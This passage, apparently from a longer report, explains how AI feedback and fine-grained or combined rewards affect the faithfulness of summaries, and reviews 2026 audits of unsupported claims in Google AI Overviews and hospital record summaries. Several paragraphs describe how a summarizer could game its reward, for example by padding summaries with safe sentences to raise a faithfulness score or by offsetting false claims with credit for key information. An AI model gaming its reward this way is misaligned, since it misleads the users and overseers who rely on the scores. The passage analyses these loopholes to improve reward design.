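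Human evaluators preferred summaries from the model trained on PaLM's labels to the supervised model's 71% of the time. They preferred those from a model trained on human comparisons 73% of the time, and when the two were compared directly, each won half the time. Since people made the final judgments, the summarizer could not have achieved these results merely by exploiting biases in PaLM's labels. Lee and colleagues estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones.

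PaLM 2 L agreed with the human raters' choices 78% of the time, and the smallest PaLM 2 model 62.7%. Lee and colleagues compare the 78% with the 73–77% agreement between people that Stiennon and colleagues reported, but they tested PaLM only on pairs where the rater had been highly confident, which are easier to judge.

These labels still record one overall preference, and they brought no clear gain in faithfulness. Lee and colleagues noticed that the model trained on human feedback sometimes invented details, such as the age of a post's author, when the model trained on AI feedback did not. But when annotators ranked 70 examples for accuracy, coverage and coherence without knowing which model wrote which, the differences were not statistically significant. The AI-feedback model also invented content, ending several summaries with "How do I get over this?", a question neither stated nor implied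 in the posts.

AI feedback began with such pairwise preferences and later expanded to rewards based on explicit lists of criteria, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). Song and colleagues tested whether more detailed judgments make better feedback. They collected summaries of 14,000 documents by 13 models and had Llama 3 models judge them in four ways. The most detailed method scores three qualities:

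- faithfulness, the share of the summary's sentences that the source supports;
- completeness, the share of the document's key facts that the summary includes;
- conciseness, the share of the summary's sentences that contain a key fact.

For each method, they paired high-scoring summaries with lower-scoring ones and used DPO to train Llama 3 8B on 92,000 pairs. Human annotators then assessed the same three qualities in summaries of 70 documents.

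| Feedback used to train Llama 3 8B | Faithfulness | Completeness | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.902 | 0.636 | 0.784 |
| One overall score, from the 8B model | 0.868 | 0.669 | 0.826 |
| One overall score, from the 70B model | 0.947 | 0.675 | 0.840 |
| One score per quality, from the 70B model | 0.925 | 0.664 | 0.869 |
| Sentence-by-sentence and fact-by-fact, from the 70B model | 0.980 | 0.697 | 0.959 |

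The most detailed feedback reduced unsupported sentences from about 10% to 2%. Overall scores made faithfulness worse when the small model was the judge, but produced more than half of the total gain when the large model was. Asking for separate scores did not help by itself. With only 70 documents, the smaller differences in the table may be due to chance.

The broad scores failed partly because the judges gave nearly all recent language models high marks and older summarizers low ones. Between 89% and 95% of the preferred summaries came from the recent models, so training on the pairs mostly taught Llama to write like those models. Checking each sentence revealed good summaries by older models and faults in summaries by recent ones, and choosing between such summaries depends more on content.

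Song and colleagues also trained on one quality at a time and measured the results automatically. Training for completeness raised the completeness score by 0.057 but lowered faithfulness by 0.018, perhaps because a summary with more claims has more chances to contain an error. Training for conciseness lowered completeness by 0.090. Training for faithfulness raised faithfulness by 0.078 and barely lowered completeness, so in this experiment the model became more accurate without saying much less.

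Supervised training on the same documents was less effective than DPO with detailed feedback, which raised Llama's automatic faithfulness score from 0.864 to 0.931. Training on the best of the 13 model summaries for each document raised the score to 0.894, while training on the datasets' own human summaries lowered it to 0.774.

If faithfulness is scored as the share of sentences that the source supports, a model can raise its score by adding safe sentences. A summary with one false sentence out of two scores 50%, and adding three supported sentences raises that to 80%. The conciseness score counteracts this only if the extra sentences contain no key facts. An entailment test of the whole summary is harder to exploit, since a single false claim should make the summary fail.

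### Combining several rewards

A combined reward adds up several measures so that a model can't get a high total by maximizing only one. Mei, Zuo and colleagues (2026) used one in *Beyond Overlap Metrics* to train a model to summarize conversations, where a summarizer can easily attribute a statement to the wrong speaker. After supervised training, they used GRPO with a reward that combined similarity of meaning to the reference (weight 1), ROUGE (0.5), closeness to the reference's length (0.3) and a model's score of the summary against written criteria (1). Key information made up 40% of the criteria score, correct inferences about attitudes and motives 30%, faithfulness 20% and conciseness 10%.

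Faithfulness therefore has an explicit weight of only 0.2 out of 2.8, or about 7%, while 64% of the weight rewards resemblance to the reference. Even within the written criteria, a summary can make up for a false claim by scoring higher on key information. If the claim lowers the faithfulness score by half of its maximum, raising the key information score by a quarter of its maximum offsets the loss. The credit for inferring motives could also encourage guessing, although the instructions penalize fabrication.

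Adding the written criteria still helped considerably on SAMSum, a collection of short English messenger chats. The share of claims that an automatic detector counted as supported rose from 0.685 to 0.835, while ROUGE-1 fell from 50.8 to 49.8. A separate reward model also scored the new summaries higher. Neither evaluator supplied the training reward, so the summarizer could not directly learn to exploit either one, but both may share some of that reward's flaws.

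No people rated the summaries in this comparison, and the detector's scores are hard to interpret. It gave the human references 0.755 and GPT-5's summaries 0.614, which is surprisingly low for a strong model summarizing a short chat. The detector may be penalizing reasonable inferences or paraphrases. Mei and colleagues left out the written criteria on the Chinese dataset because they had no suitable detector, so the evidence for this part of the reward comes only from English chats.

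### Deployed summaries in 2026

Google's AI Overviews, which appear above the search results, summarize several web pages and cite them. In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) ran 55,393 trending searches in March and April 2026 and collected 7,583 overviews. A language model, Grok 4.1 Fast, split these into 98,020 claims and compared each with the full text of the cited pages.

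| Result | Share of claims |
|---|---|
| Supported directly | 84.6% |
| Supported in broader or less specific terms | 4.4% |
| Not mentioned in the cited pages | 7.0% |
| Contradicted by a cited page | 2.7% |
| Cited pages conflict with one another | 1.4% |

The last three rows add up to 11.0% (after rounding). In one contradicted claim, an overview described the Artemis II mission as orbiting the Moon, but according to the cited page, the spacecraft would loop around it without entering orbit. Two annotators checked 100 of Grok's verdicts and agreed with 98. However, the researchers could not collect text from social media and video sites, which Google cites often, so some claims in the "not mentioned" row may have had support there.

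A second audit found much weaker support for medical answers. Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, submitted 3,611 health questions to Google in September 2026. They estimate that the cited pages supported 56.7% of the statements that had a citation, and 20.8% of all statements were factual claims with no citation. One overview included advice for a parent to keep a child awake after a bump on the head, but none of its cited pages contained that advice.

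Several differences between the audits could explain the gap. Half of the trending searches were about sports, whereas the health questions were long and often complex. Agnoli and colleagues judged whole statements, which may contain several claims, and used a different classifier, correcting for its tendency to reject statements that people accepted. Other checkers have the same weakness. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026), annotators confirmed 97% of one checker's "supported" labels on long answers but only 65% of its "unsupported" ones. A reward based on such labels would often penalize a model for accurate statements.

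Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) reports on a preprint by Bodanki, Capone and colleagues about a tool that summarizes patient records in a seven-hospital system. An automatic detector split 671 summaries into 40,452 units of content and flagged 11.79% of them as unsupported, or about seven per summary. Physicians agreed with the detector on 96.95% of units in a validation set of only five summaries. If physicians disagreed with the detector on about 3% of all units, the true rate could be between about 9% and 15%.

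*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* describes an experiment on clinical notes that found a much lower rate. Clinicians checked 12,999 sentences and found invented content in 1.47% of them and omissions at a rate of 3.45%. The systems, tasks and units of measurement all differ, so the rate of invented content can't be compared directly with the rate of unsupported claims in AI Overviews. An AI Overview contains about 13 claims on average, so if 11% of claims were unsupported and the errors were independent, 78% of overviews would contain at least one. Errors probably cluster, which would make the real share lower.

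These audits show that unsupported claims remain common in widely used products, whatever training the underlying models received. They can't show how much any kind of feedback helped, because none compared versions of the same product trained differently. Searching for pages, selecting passages and attaching citations can also introduce errors before or after the model writes. To isolate the effect of training, researchers would have to give differently trained versions of a model the same documents and have people check the claims, as Roit and colleagues and Song and colleagues did on a small scale.

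A faithfulness reward also cannot detect some failures. The hospital tool drew on an average of only 5.8% of a patient's available notes. A summary could pass every entailment test against those notes and still leave out a diagnosis recorded in the other 94%.
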